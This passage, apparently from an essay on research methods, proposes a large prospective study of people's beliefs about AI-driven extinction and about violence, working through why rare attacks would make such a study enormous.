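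A better study would measure people's extinction beliefs, their convictions about AI and their convictions about violence before anyone acted, and then follow them. It would have to be enormous, because if 1 in 400,000 strongly convinced people ever attacked someone, a study of 10,000 of them would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of including an attacker. Researchers could more easily ask whether people would excuse a lie, a blockade or a broken window, though the answers would not show what those people would do themselves.
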